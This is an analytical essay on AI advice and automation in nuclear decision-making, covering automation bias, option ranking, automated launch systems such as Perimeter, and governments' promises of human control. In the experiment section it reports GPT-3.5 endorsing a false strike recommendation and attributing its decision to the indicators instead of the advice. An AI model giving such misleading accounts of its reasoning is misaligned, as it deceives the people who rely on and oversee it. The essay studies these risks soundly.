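Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* extends the term to handing too much of one's thinking to a machine, and ranks it first among the dangers of human-machine teams. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the unjustified rejection of correct advice from a machine. The same officer can make both errors, for instance by accepting any software output about radar tracks but dismissing any about an opponent's intentions.

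Suppose an officer has to judge whether each of a series of warnings is real. Working alone, the officer is right 80% of the time, and the software is right 90% of the time. How often the two are right together depends on what the officer does with the advice:

accuracy of the pair = (software's accuracy × share of correct advice accepted) + (software's error rate × share of wrong advice rejected)

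| What the officer does | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Pair is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the software | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always accepts its advice | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Accepts nearly everything and catches few errors | 97% | 10% | 88% |
| Accepts nearly everything but catches half the errors | 97% | 50% | 92% |

The first row assumes that the officer and the software make their mistakes independently. In the third row, the pair does slightly worse than the software would alone. A less accurate program can sometimes be the better choice. One that was right only 85% of the time would bring the pair's accuracy to 94% if its mistakes were obvious enough for the officer to catch 80% of them.

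These percentages count every mistake equally. An officer who takes too long to dismiss a test launch loses a few minutes, but a leader who believes a false warning of attack could start a nuclear war. Software could reduce the total number of mistakes and still cause more of the second kind, if people were already good at dismissing false warnings without it.

### A warning that contradicts the evidence

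A survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis put 113 people in roughly Petrov's position in 1983, with a computer reporting danger that the other evidence did not support. Participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. They read 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch, and decided whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but the researcher controlled its contents.

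After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group's AI seemed reliable throughout, while the other group's AI made an obvious mistake by reporting a very high risk in a calm situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators again looked fairly safe, but the AI gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

| Group | Share that struck first in the fifth crisis |
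|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had made an obvious mistake | 9.1% |
| AI that had seemed reliable | 31.4% |

Across all the crises, people tended to strike once they put the chance of a launch at about 61%. The AI's estimate was 67%, so accepting it could be enough to lead someone to strike.

The participants had little reason for their trust. A program that avoids obvious mistakes only 80% of the time has a 41% chance of getting through four crises without making one. But the participants had just over four seconds for each indicator, so their reliance on a summary is understandable.

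Two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, took the same test, with ten runs in each condition. Neither struck in the fifth crisis when it had no AI advice. With advice from the AI that had seemed reliable, GPT-3.5 struck in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of those nine runs, GPT-3.5 did not mention the advice among its reasons and wrote that the indicators themselves looked dangerous. These models are old and ten runs is very few, but the result is a warning about using one model to check another. If the second model is given the first one's conclusion, it may repeat it with new reasons, and the leader will think that two advisers reached it separately.

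The percentages also make the human result look more solid than it is. In the group with the reliable AI, 11 of 35 people chose to strike, compared with 3 of 34 and 4 of 44 in the other groups, so the main finding depends on about eight extra people. About 68% of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same wrong assessment from a human expert, so people may have been deferring to advice in general rather than to AI.

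The effect could be weaker or stronger in a real crisis. Leaders would probably take far more care than people answering a survey, and they may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under much greater stress, face thousands of indicators that nobody could read in time, and perhaps have years of good experience with the software.

### Cadets, soldiers and a false report about a ship

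Military training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public, and found the cadets less prone to automation bias and better calibrated in their views of AI. It also found that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion. Cadets have little command experience, though, and the study recommends similar experiments with mid- and late-career officers.

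Experienced users may even distrust the machine. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a close replica of a real AI system for military targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes its main finding of strong algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage. Nuclear strikes would cause extreme collateral damage, so the finding supports the doubt raised at AI Frontiers that leaders would follow a machine against their own judgement. But it should not reassure supporters of AI advice, because a leader who rejects software's advice to strike may also reject its correct warning that a strike would fail.

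Reports from the war in Gaza suggest that Israeli personnel behaved differently. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that early in the war they often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, treats this as overreliance on AI. The survey and the reports could both be right, because survey respondents aren't under pressure from a commander to find more targets quickly, and that kind of pressure may matter more than what a soldier thinks of AI.

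In 2026, a false report produced with AI nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to CNN reporting described in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship carried components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which went out to others in the military. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials called off the operation.

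Accounts differ on who found the mistake. Schuler credits officials who looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at the command.

Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That seems right for the analyst, but less so for the officers who acted on the report. They may not have known that AI had produced it, and the familiar format gave them no reason to ask. People cannot correct for their trust in software if they don't know they are using software. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while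 seeing less of what it is based on.

### Numbing, overload and speed

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI systems could trigger a nuclear war by worsening ordinary human weaknesses. They point to cognitive blind spots, information overload and faster escalation spirals.

One such blind spot is psychic numbing, which the psychologist Slovic (2023) defines as indifference to the suffering and death of large numbers of people. A forecast of 400,000 deaths does not feel ten times as bad as a forecast of 40,000. Software that estimates deaths will usually report them as a total, the form least likely to make a leader feel what a strike would do. Its designers could add photographs of the city or descriptions of the injuries, but officials who want a calm, efficient briefing may not ask for them.

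In survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that psychic numbing, emotional reactions and the choice of comparison all increased support for nuclear strikes, particularly among people with strongly punitive attitudes. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected number of American troop deaths rose. This last change may be rational, since saving soldiers is a real reason to act. But a forecast of troop losses, which software can produce in seconds, may therefore change even a reluctant leader's mind, whether or not the forecast is accurate.

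Information overload is harder to blame on AI, because software can also summarise a thousand reports on one page. The leader then depends on the summary, as the people in the North Korea experiment did, and too short a summary can lead to the same mistake as too much information.

The danger of speed is easiest to see when a false alarm leads to real evidence of a threat. Suppose software wrongly reports that an opponent is preparing to attack, and the leader puts nuclear forces on alert. The opponent notices and does the same. The software now detects a real alert, so its next assessment is more alarming and better supported. Diplomats have time to ask what is going on if each step takes a day, but probably not if each takes ten minutes.

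Slovic and Lin (2020) warned that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to make decisions about nuclear weapons, and that social media makes such reactions more likely. More time would help, but careful thought can go wrong too. Slovic describes a "prominence effect", in which people torn between several goals pick the option that is best on one prominent attribute and pay little attention to the rest. One of his examples is using a nuclear bomb to win a war despite the immense harm. Software that ranks options by a single score would encourage the prominence effect.

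### Lin's five principles

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin of Stanford University is less pessimistic than most writers on the subject, and sorts uses of AI by how much depends on them. At one extreme is the decision to launch, where Lin considers using AI absurd. At the other is the auto-complete function in the word processor on which an officer writes a report, which worries nobody. The uses worth arguing about lie in between, such as predicting which parts will fail, planning a cruise missile's route before a war, combining sensor data, or proposing courses of action to a commander. Lin offers five principles for judging them:

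1. People remain the most important element in nuclear command and control. Several governments have promised to keep a human "in the loop", but Lin thinks this is not enough. An automated system could process all the satellite and radar data and give the leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader would be in the loop but would know nothing except what the software reported. Lin therefore prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", although they have no firm definition.
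2. Governments should judge the risks of AI together with the rest of their nuclear posture. A false alert is more dangerous in a country that might launch on warning to save its silo-based missiles than in one that has no such missiles.
3. Countries are very unlikely to agree on acceptable limits to AI that threatens each other's nuclear forces. Satellites can observe silos and submarines under construction, but inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a government could disguise that code's purpose.
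4. A country can reduce the risks that come from its own use of AI by choosing the uses carefully.
5. AI could strengthen human control in some areas. For example, it could flag worrying changes in the conduct or finances of people with access to nuclear weapons, so that someone can review them, or recognise an authorised person by the way they walk.

The first principle matters most for AI advice. Lin's example suggests a practical test of meaningful control, which is whether the leader would still have enough information to decide if the software failed during a crisis. A leader without that information also cannot tell when the software is wrong.

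To apply the fourth principle, Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The table applies them to two uses.

| Condition | Checking a target record against recent images | Recommending a strike during a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Not always | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Very little |
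| There is a clear right answer to test against | Usually | No |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Yes, if staff still prepare their own briefing |
| Something can limit the damage if it fails | Yes, until the attack | No, once the missiles have left |

Lin considers a use of AI more sensible the more of the conditions it meets, but does not add them up into a score. By this standard, recommending a strike is close to the worst use of AI, and checking records is one of the better ones. Only the third row would improve much in a slower crisis.

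Lin also describes a danger that these rules would not cover if a government applied them only to nuclear systems. An AI might have authority to use conventional weapons against satellites that help an opponent aim its own conventional weapons. If the opponent's nuclear forces also rely on those satellites, the opponent may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming.

### Ten minutes and three options

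Software that only proposes options can still influence which one a person chooses, even if everything it lists is true.

Suppose that two nuclear-armed countries are at war, and one leader learns that ten enemy missile launchers are preparing to leave their base. In ten minutes they will be gone. Software offers three options, with these invented estimates:

| Option | Chance of destroying the launchers | Chance of general nuclear war, best estimate | Plausible range |
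|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike on the base | 90% | 4% | 1–40% |
| Conventional strike on the base | 60% | 3% | 1–15% |
| Hold fire and disperse own forces | 0% | 5% | 2–10% |

The same estimates can put a different option first depending on which column the software sorts by. The nuclear strike comes first if the software sorts by the chance of destroying the launchers, the conventional strike if it sorts by the best estimate of the risk of general war, and holding fire if it sorts by the worst case. Whoever chooses the column therefore determines which option comes first, and because of the prominence effect, the leader may well treat that column as the one that matters most.

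The order in which options are presented would matter even for a leader with no psychological weaknesses, because time is limited. If the leader has ten minutes to consider three options and spends six on questions about the first, only four remain for the other two.

The list can also steer the leader by what it includes and leaves out. If its designers told the software to show only options with at least an even chance of destroying the launchers, holding fire would disappear, leaving the leader to choose between two attacks. If they added an all-out strike on every enemy base, the nuclear strike on one base might start to look moderate. The table has no column for civilian deaths, so someone would have to ask about them. It also omits the option of telephoning the other leader. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines an extreme case in which an AI highlights a single building on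 a targeting screen full of them while aircraft run low on fuel. The officer could still choose another building, but is unlikely to.

The percentages on a screen can also mislead. If the screen shows "90%" beside the nuclear strike, a hurried leader may take it as confidence that the strike is the right choice, when it is only the chance of destroying the launchers. If the screen shows a 4% risk of general war without the range, the leader can't see that the true figure could be 40%.

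Human staff can steer a president in all of these ways, and sometimes do on purpose. But a president can ask the officer in the room why one option comes first. People may have chosen the software's sorting rule years earlier, and it would have the same effect in every crisis until someone noticed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover software that gives commanders ranked courses of action.

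Some of this is easy to fix. A government could require every list to include an option without an attack, show civilian deaths and the range for each estimate, and let the leader sort the options.

### What the remedies cost

Other remedies take up some of the leader's ten minutes. The times below are rough guesses.

| Remedy | Preparation before a crisis | Leader's time during the crisis |
|---|---|---|
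| A second team that works from the original data | Separate staff, data links and software | 2 minutes if the teams disagree |
| Ranges in place of single figures | New displays and practice in reading them | 1–2 minutes |
| An officer who argues against the recommendation | Regular exercises | 2 minutes |
| No AI for recommending options | Staff who can do the work themselves | None, but staff may examine fewer options |

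The first three together would take five or six of the ten minutes. They would leave only one or two of the seven minutes on Blair's timetable for a missile attack.

A second team can do most of its work while the first is preparing its briefing, so it adds almost no delay when the two agree. As with a second sensor, the benefit depends on how independent the two teams' errors are. If half of each team's errors come from data that they share, two teams that are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The second team must also reach its conclusion before it learns the first team's, especially if it uses a language model.

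Showing uncertainty helps a leader notice when an estimate is too weak to act on. Explaining the estimate is less clearly useful. *Black Box Warfare* found that features explaining the system's output reduced people's reluctance to rely on algorithms. This helps only when the advice is right, because a convincing explanation can also lead people to accept wrong advice. The explanation may also be false, as it was when GPT-3.5's explanation attributed its decision to strike to the indicators.

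Training seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, because most of the work comes before the crisis. In the North Korea experiment, people who had seen the AI fail once were no more likely to strike than people who had no AI. However, the experiment tested them only with a wrong warning, and they might have dismissed a correct one just as readily. The West Point study gives reason to worry about this, because training that reduces automation bias may not reduce algorithm aversion. Exercises should therefore include correct warnings that look implausible as well as false ones that look convincing. An officer assigned to argue against the software needs the same practice, or everyone will soon treat the objections as routine and ignore them.

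The simplest rule is not to use AI for some functions, and Lin's conditions are a good reason to apply that rule to strike recommendations. It would be hard to enforce lower in the chain of command. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models at every level of classification. A president who banned AI from the final briefing could still receive a conclusion that an analyst got from a chatbot, as the officers who nearly boarded the Chinese ship did.

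A ban therefore also needs a rule that every report identify which parts came from AI and what evidence they rest on. Adding this information would take analysts some time, but reading it would take the leader only a few seconds. Schuler notes that the American military has no single standard for verifying information that AI produces. According to Keating, Palantir changed its software after the strike on the school at Minab to re-check the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. The re-check should catch some errors, but it could also give officers another reason not to check for themselves.

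## Advice or authority: automated launch and the promise of human control

Every remedy for bad advice assumes that a leader remains free to reject the advice. The best argument for delegating the launch itself to a machine is that this freedom can weaken a nuclear threat, because an opponent may expect the leader to back down.

### Why a leader might give up the choice

Suppose a country will lose 10 if its opponent crosses a line, such as a border, and 100 if there is a nuclear war. It threatens to answer any crossing with nuclear weapons. If the opponent crosses anyway, carrying out the threat would raise the country's loss from 10 to 100, so a sensible leader would not do it. The opponent can work this out in advance, and the threat does not deter it.

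If a machine will launch automatically and the opponent knows this, crossing the line would mean nuclear war for both, so the opponent holds back. The country loses nothing, and it is better off because it gave up the choice of whether to launch.

The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea of commitment in the 1960s. The usual illustration is a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

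Schelling also described a less drastic method, the "threat that leaves something to chance". In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, since both would die. But a climber who moves closer to the edge makes a fatal slip more likely, and the other may give in to avoid it.

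Governments can raise the risk of nuclear war without computers. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists several ways, such as putting forces on hair-trigger alert or letting junior commanders order a launch. In each case a person still has to decide to fire, and may refuse. An automated system removes more of that choice, so Schwartz and Horowitz expect opponents to take threats backed by one more seriously. The risk of an accidental launch may also make those threats more effective.

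The commitment is weaker than the theory suggests, because people would still have to build the machine, switch it on and decide whether to include an override. Leaders would have good reason to want one, and their opponents would know it. In a game of chicken, a driver can see the other throw out the steering wheel, but nobody outside a government can see what its software will do, so a threat to launch by machine can also be a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz answer that an opponent may act more cautiously if it thinks there is some chance that the machine is real and switched on.

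### What Perimeter did, and what people still did

The Soviet Union went part of the way towards automatic launch during the Cold War. It built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which Schwartz and Horowitz say may still be active in some form. It worked in steps:

1. People switched the system on.
2. A network of sensors measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
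3. If the sensors detected an explosion, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

The official in the bunker then had to decide whether to launch. Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority, not the launch itself, and its simple rules did not require machine learning. But that official, alone with a dead telephone line, might have known little beyond what the system reported, and probably too little to pass Lin's test of meaningful control.

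Perimeter's trigger was safer than one based on a warning of approaching missiles. None of the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 involved a nuclear explosion, so none would have met its conditions. An accidental explosion at a Soviet base might have met them if communications had failed at the same time.

It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the leadership, so Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call it fundamentally defensive in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. It might even have made false warnings less dangerous by giving leaders less reason to launch before any missiles landed.

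### An experiment with British members of parliament

An automated system could also support aggression. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people in a threatened country might respond. They asked members of the British public and parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

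The scenario had two main versions. In one, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, a Russian AI system would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

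The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 respondents from the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It left out the statement that a computer or Putin would make the final decision, because such strong wording might have exaggerated the effect. A third survey, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 MPs. Each member of the public read one version of the threat, while each MP read both, in random order.

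The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automated.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for using missiles or aircraft against Russian forces | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
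| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

In the first survey, 20% of respondents strongly opposed intervention when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin would decide whether to carry it out. Automation made the threat more effective, but 42% to 47% of respondents still supported intervening, depending on the version.

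The MPs' answers don't fit the theory well. The MPs were less willing to intervene, but they didn't think a Russian strike was more likely, which they should have if automation works by making a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if a machine was in control. A difference of nine points among 117 people amounts to about ten MPs, so the result needs repeating.

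The experiment also left out how hard it would be for the country making the threat to convince others that the machine is on. Intelligence agencies might disagree about that for weeks. The survey measured individuals' first reactions, while a real British government would consult its allies and might look for a way to disable the system.

Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to hurt Russia politically. But in the first survey, it did not significantly increase respondents' sense of threat, their support for military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament, compared with an explicit threat that Putin would carry out himself. These measures may have had little room to rise, because any nuclear threat from Russia was already alarming. Even so, the result removes one reason for an aggressive government to avoid automation.

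Schwartz and Horowitz warn that other governments may find automated launch tempting, though they do not recommend it. AI Frontiers predicts that governments will never hand launch decisions to machines, but that prediction is less reliable if automating launch would help a government win a crisis.

### The case for an American Dead Hand, and the objections

Schwartz and Horowitz report that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand. In their view, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave a president too little time to respond, or destroy the command system before an order gets out. If retaliation were automatic, an opponent would gain nothing by killing the president first.

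The fear behind the proposal is reasonable, but the United States has other ways to deal with it. Its submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike. It has also relied on people, not machines, to respond if its leaders are killed. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to launch in some circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Delegating to officers has its own dangers, but an officer can notice, as Petrov did, that a warning makes no sense.

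The machine would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on the American leadership is 1 in 10,000 a year, the machine would halve it, and an accidental launch would be as bad as the attack. The machine would prevent one attack every 20,000 years on average, so it would do more good than harm only if it launched by accident less often than that. To be 95% confident of this from experience alone, engineers would have to watch it run for about 60,000 years without an accidental launch. They could test it faster in simulations, but only under conditions they had thought of.

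A supporter of automated launch could assume a higher chance of attack, which would allow the machine more errors. If that chance were 1 in 100 a year, the limit would be one mistaken launch in 200 years. But a country in that much danger would also face frequent crises, when its sensors would pick up real military activity and mistakes would be more likely.

Automated systems in other fields have failed badly. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of cities after a mistaken nuclear launch could not be reversed. Someone might also hack a launch system to start a war between two other countries or to prevent retaliation.

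Another objection is loss of control. A leader who makes a threat usually wants to be able to withdraw it, for instance when the opponent offers a deal. In the Estonian scenario, NATO and Russia might agree on a ceasefire, and a NATO aircraft whose crew had not heard about it might still take off and trigger a nuclear launch. An override would prevent this, but it would also weaken the commitment by giving the leader back the choice that the machine was supposed to remove.

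If automation did help a country win a crisis, its rivals would have reason to copy it. In a game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing out the steering wheel, but if both drivers do it, they crash. More automated systems would also mean more chances of error. If all nine nuclear states had an automated launch system, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistaken launch every year, there would be about a 9% chance of at least one within a decade. Other countries' systems might launch in response before anyone could explain the mistake.

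These objections are weaker against a system like Perimeter, which acts only after a nuclear explosion and leaves the launch to a person. They are strongest against the system in the Estonian scenario, which would start a nuclear war in response to conventional aircraft. Automation is most useful for coercion when its trigger is something an opponent might plausibly do, but such triggers are also the easiest to set off by mistake.

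### What seven governments have promised

All of the nine nuclear states except Israel and North Korea have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons or their use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements, which differ a good deal in what they cover.

The United Kingdom promised in June 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. That August, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, used nearly the same words in October.

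Paul Dean, a US arms control official, asked China and Russia to match the American promise of human control, according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Congress put a version of this into law in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which states that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires "positive human actions". In May 2026, the Trump administration renewed the American promise in its report to that year's NPT conference.

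The table compares the wording of the main statements. "Assumed" means the text takes for granted that a leader makes the decision. The Blueprint for Action came out of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, and the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan endorsed it.

| Statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying it out | The information behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
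| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Assumed | Yes | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Assumed | Yes | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Assumed | Yes | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| US report, 2026 | Assumed | Yes | Yes |
| Section 1638, on human action | Assumed | Yes | No |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Yes, as "political control" | Unclear | No |
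| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | In general terms | In general terms | No |
| Russian report, 2026 | In general terms | In general terms | No |
| Indian statement, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Pakistani statement on military AI | Yes | No | No |

None of these passages mentions targeting, warning or advice by name, and only the word "informing" could cover them. It would cover a missile warning during a crisis, and probably a list of options that software prepares for the president. It less clearly covers targets that planners chose months earlier with the help of software, although the planners' work largely determines what the president can order.

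The 2022 posture review promised a person in the loop for all "critical" actions. The 2026 report leaves out the word "critical" and promises one "in all cases". The change could make the promise stricter, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it uncritical, or looser, because a single person somewhere in the flow of information might satisfy it.

China's November 2025 white paper is about weapons in general. It calls for people to bear "ultimate responsibility" and for human control of all relevant weapons systems. The call for control matters more, because a person can be responsible for a machine's action without having chosen it.

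Russia's position is the least clear. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that it had made no public commitment like those of other nuclear powers. Russia came closer to one in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, which states that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's leaders. That is more a description of practice than a commitment, and Perimeter might well be compatible with it, since a person in a bunker takes the last step. In 2024, Russia also opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define it.

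Pakistan uses the same phrase, but it "supports" the principle and urges other states to endorse it. The Blueprint is the broader of its two commitments. India has told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control. Neither India nor China has endorsed the summit declarations, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026).

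### What it takes to keep a human in the loop

Since 2012, the Pentagon has defined a person as "in the loop" if a weapon needs a human operator to select specific targets and authorise the attack. A person who can only step in and stop the weapon is "on the loop". These definitions work for launching a missile, because someone either authorises the launch or does not, but they are little help with information, which passes through many people and programs before it reaches a president.

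Lin's worry about a leader who knows only what the software reports also applies to the staff. If an officer passes the software's estimate of a 95% chance of attack to the president, an official could say that a person controlled the step that informed the decision, because the officer could have refused to pass it on. But an officer who could not see the original data could only have guessed whether to refuse.

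Historically, the phrase has meant more than that. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* quotes a description in which people "verify and analyze the information" from the command system, deal with technical faults and make the launch decision. The officer with a single figure would not meet that standard, while the officers who caught the faulty circuit in June 1980 would, because they also had the raw sensor data.

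A government could put such a promise in writing in a sentence or two. For example, it could promise that no warning will reach the leader until a person has checked it against data the software has not processed, and that staff will prepare the options without relying on AI. None of the seven governments has done so. Keeping such a promise would take up some of the time that AI is supposed to save and limit uses of AI that commanders want.

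### What commanders want from AI

In October 2024, the head of Strategic Command said that advanced AI and data analysis gave commanders a "decision advantage" and improved deterrence. The general also saw an opportunity for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". By March 2026, a successor was calling AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's work, where they help to analyse huge streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by the Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes both.

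*AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), a study of the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, found that all of them value AI for understanding a situation, detecting threats early and supporting decisions. All five also stress human oversight, but it is unclear how far they agree on what it means.

In these statements, the commanders want AI to help with the information behind the decision, and none of them asks for a machine that can order a launch. Most of the promises do not mention this use of AI. The statement by Biden and Xi, for example, would allow software to detect the attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person then decided. The 2022 paper by the United States, the United Kingdom and France covers more, but a commander could still use AI for all three tasks and argue that a person was involved at each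 critical point.

The American promise of human control is most likely to conflict with the demand for speed. General O'Shaughnessy's idea that people should only supervise missile detection would put them "on the loop", in the Pentagon's terms. The promise now rules this out if approving a detection counts as a critical action in informing the president. Otherwise, it leaves the earliest and fastest part of the process to machines.

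Combining conventional and nuclear planning creates another gap, because the promises about nuclear decisions do not cover the danger Lin describes, that AI-controlled conventional weapons could provoke a nuclear response. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026), also by Kimball, warns that autonomous weapons could attack installations linked to an opponent's nuclear forces. Kimball writes that India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan.

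Promises of human control make the kind of coercion that Schwartz and Horowitz tested harder. A government that has publicly promised that people will always decide would have to break its word openly to threaten an automatic launch, and opponents might suspect a bluff. But a leader in a desperate crisis could break the promise in a single speech.

### Votes at the United Nations and talks that have not begun

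The UN General Assembly first took up the subject in 2025, after Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. On 1 December, 118 countries voted for it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The United Nations lists six nuclear states among the opponents: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state opposed it or abstained, which would mean that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

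The three countries behind the 2022 promise voted against the UN General Assembly's resolution on human control, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution takes note of the British and French position but goes further than the three countries had. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, while the 2022 paper covered only critical actions. It urges nuclear states to publish policies showing how they will put this into practice. It also opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which governments that rely on deterrence are unlikely to welcome.

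The United States also objects to international rules on AI more generally. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the country voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one a year earlier. The American delegation warned of a path towards "centralized control over a critical technology".

The Assembly addressed the risks of AI advice more directly than most of the national promises did. In the resolution's introduction, it expresses concern that AI could distort the setting in which leaders decide, shorten the time they have and produce misleading results. The demands are less specific. Under the resolution, states should ensure that their systems do not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, but the text sets no limit on software that recommends such a decision. General Assembly resolutions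 of this kind are not legally binding.

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026, but other meetings that year achieved little. The NPT conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), even though several governments had discussed human control in their reports to it. On 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear states boycotted the meeting, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB.

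Kimball wrote in September that the nuclear states have held no sustained talks about how to put their promises into practice. Kimball wants them to make a formal commitment to human control, ideally a binding one, and to discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block any action by an AI that could lead to nuclear escalation. Both ideas face the problem Lin raised of inspecting software. A shared definition of "informing" would at least let governments ask each other precise questions, such as whether officers can still see the original sensor data.

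Kimball's article for the Arms Control Association also proposes that nuclear states stop planning for prompt retaliation. This would make false warnings and bad recommendations less dangerous even if nobody could inspect the software.
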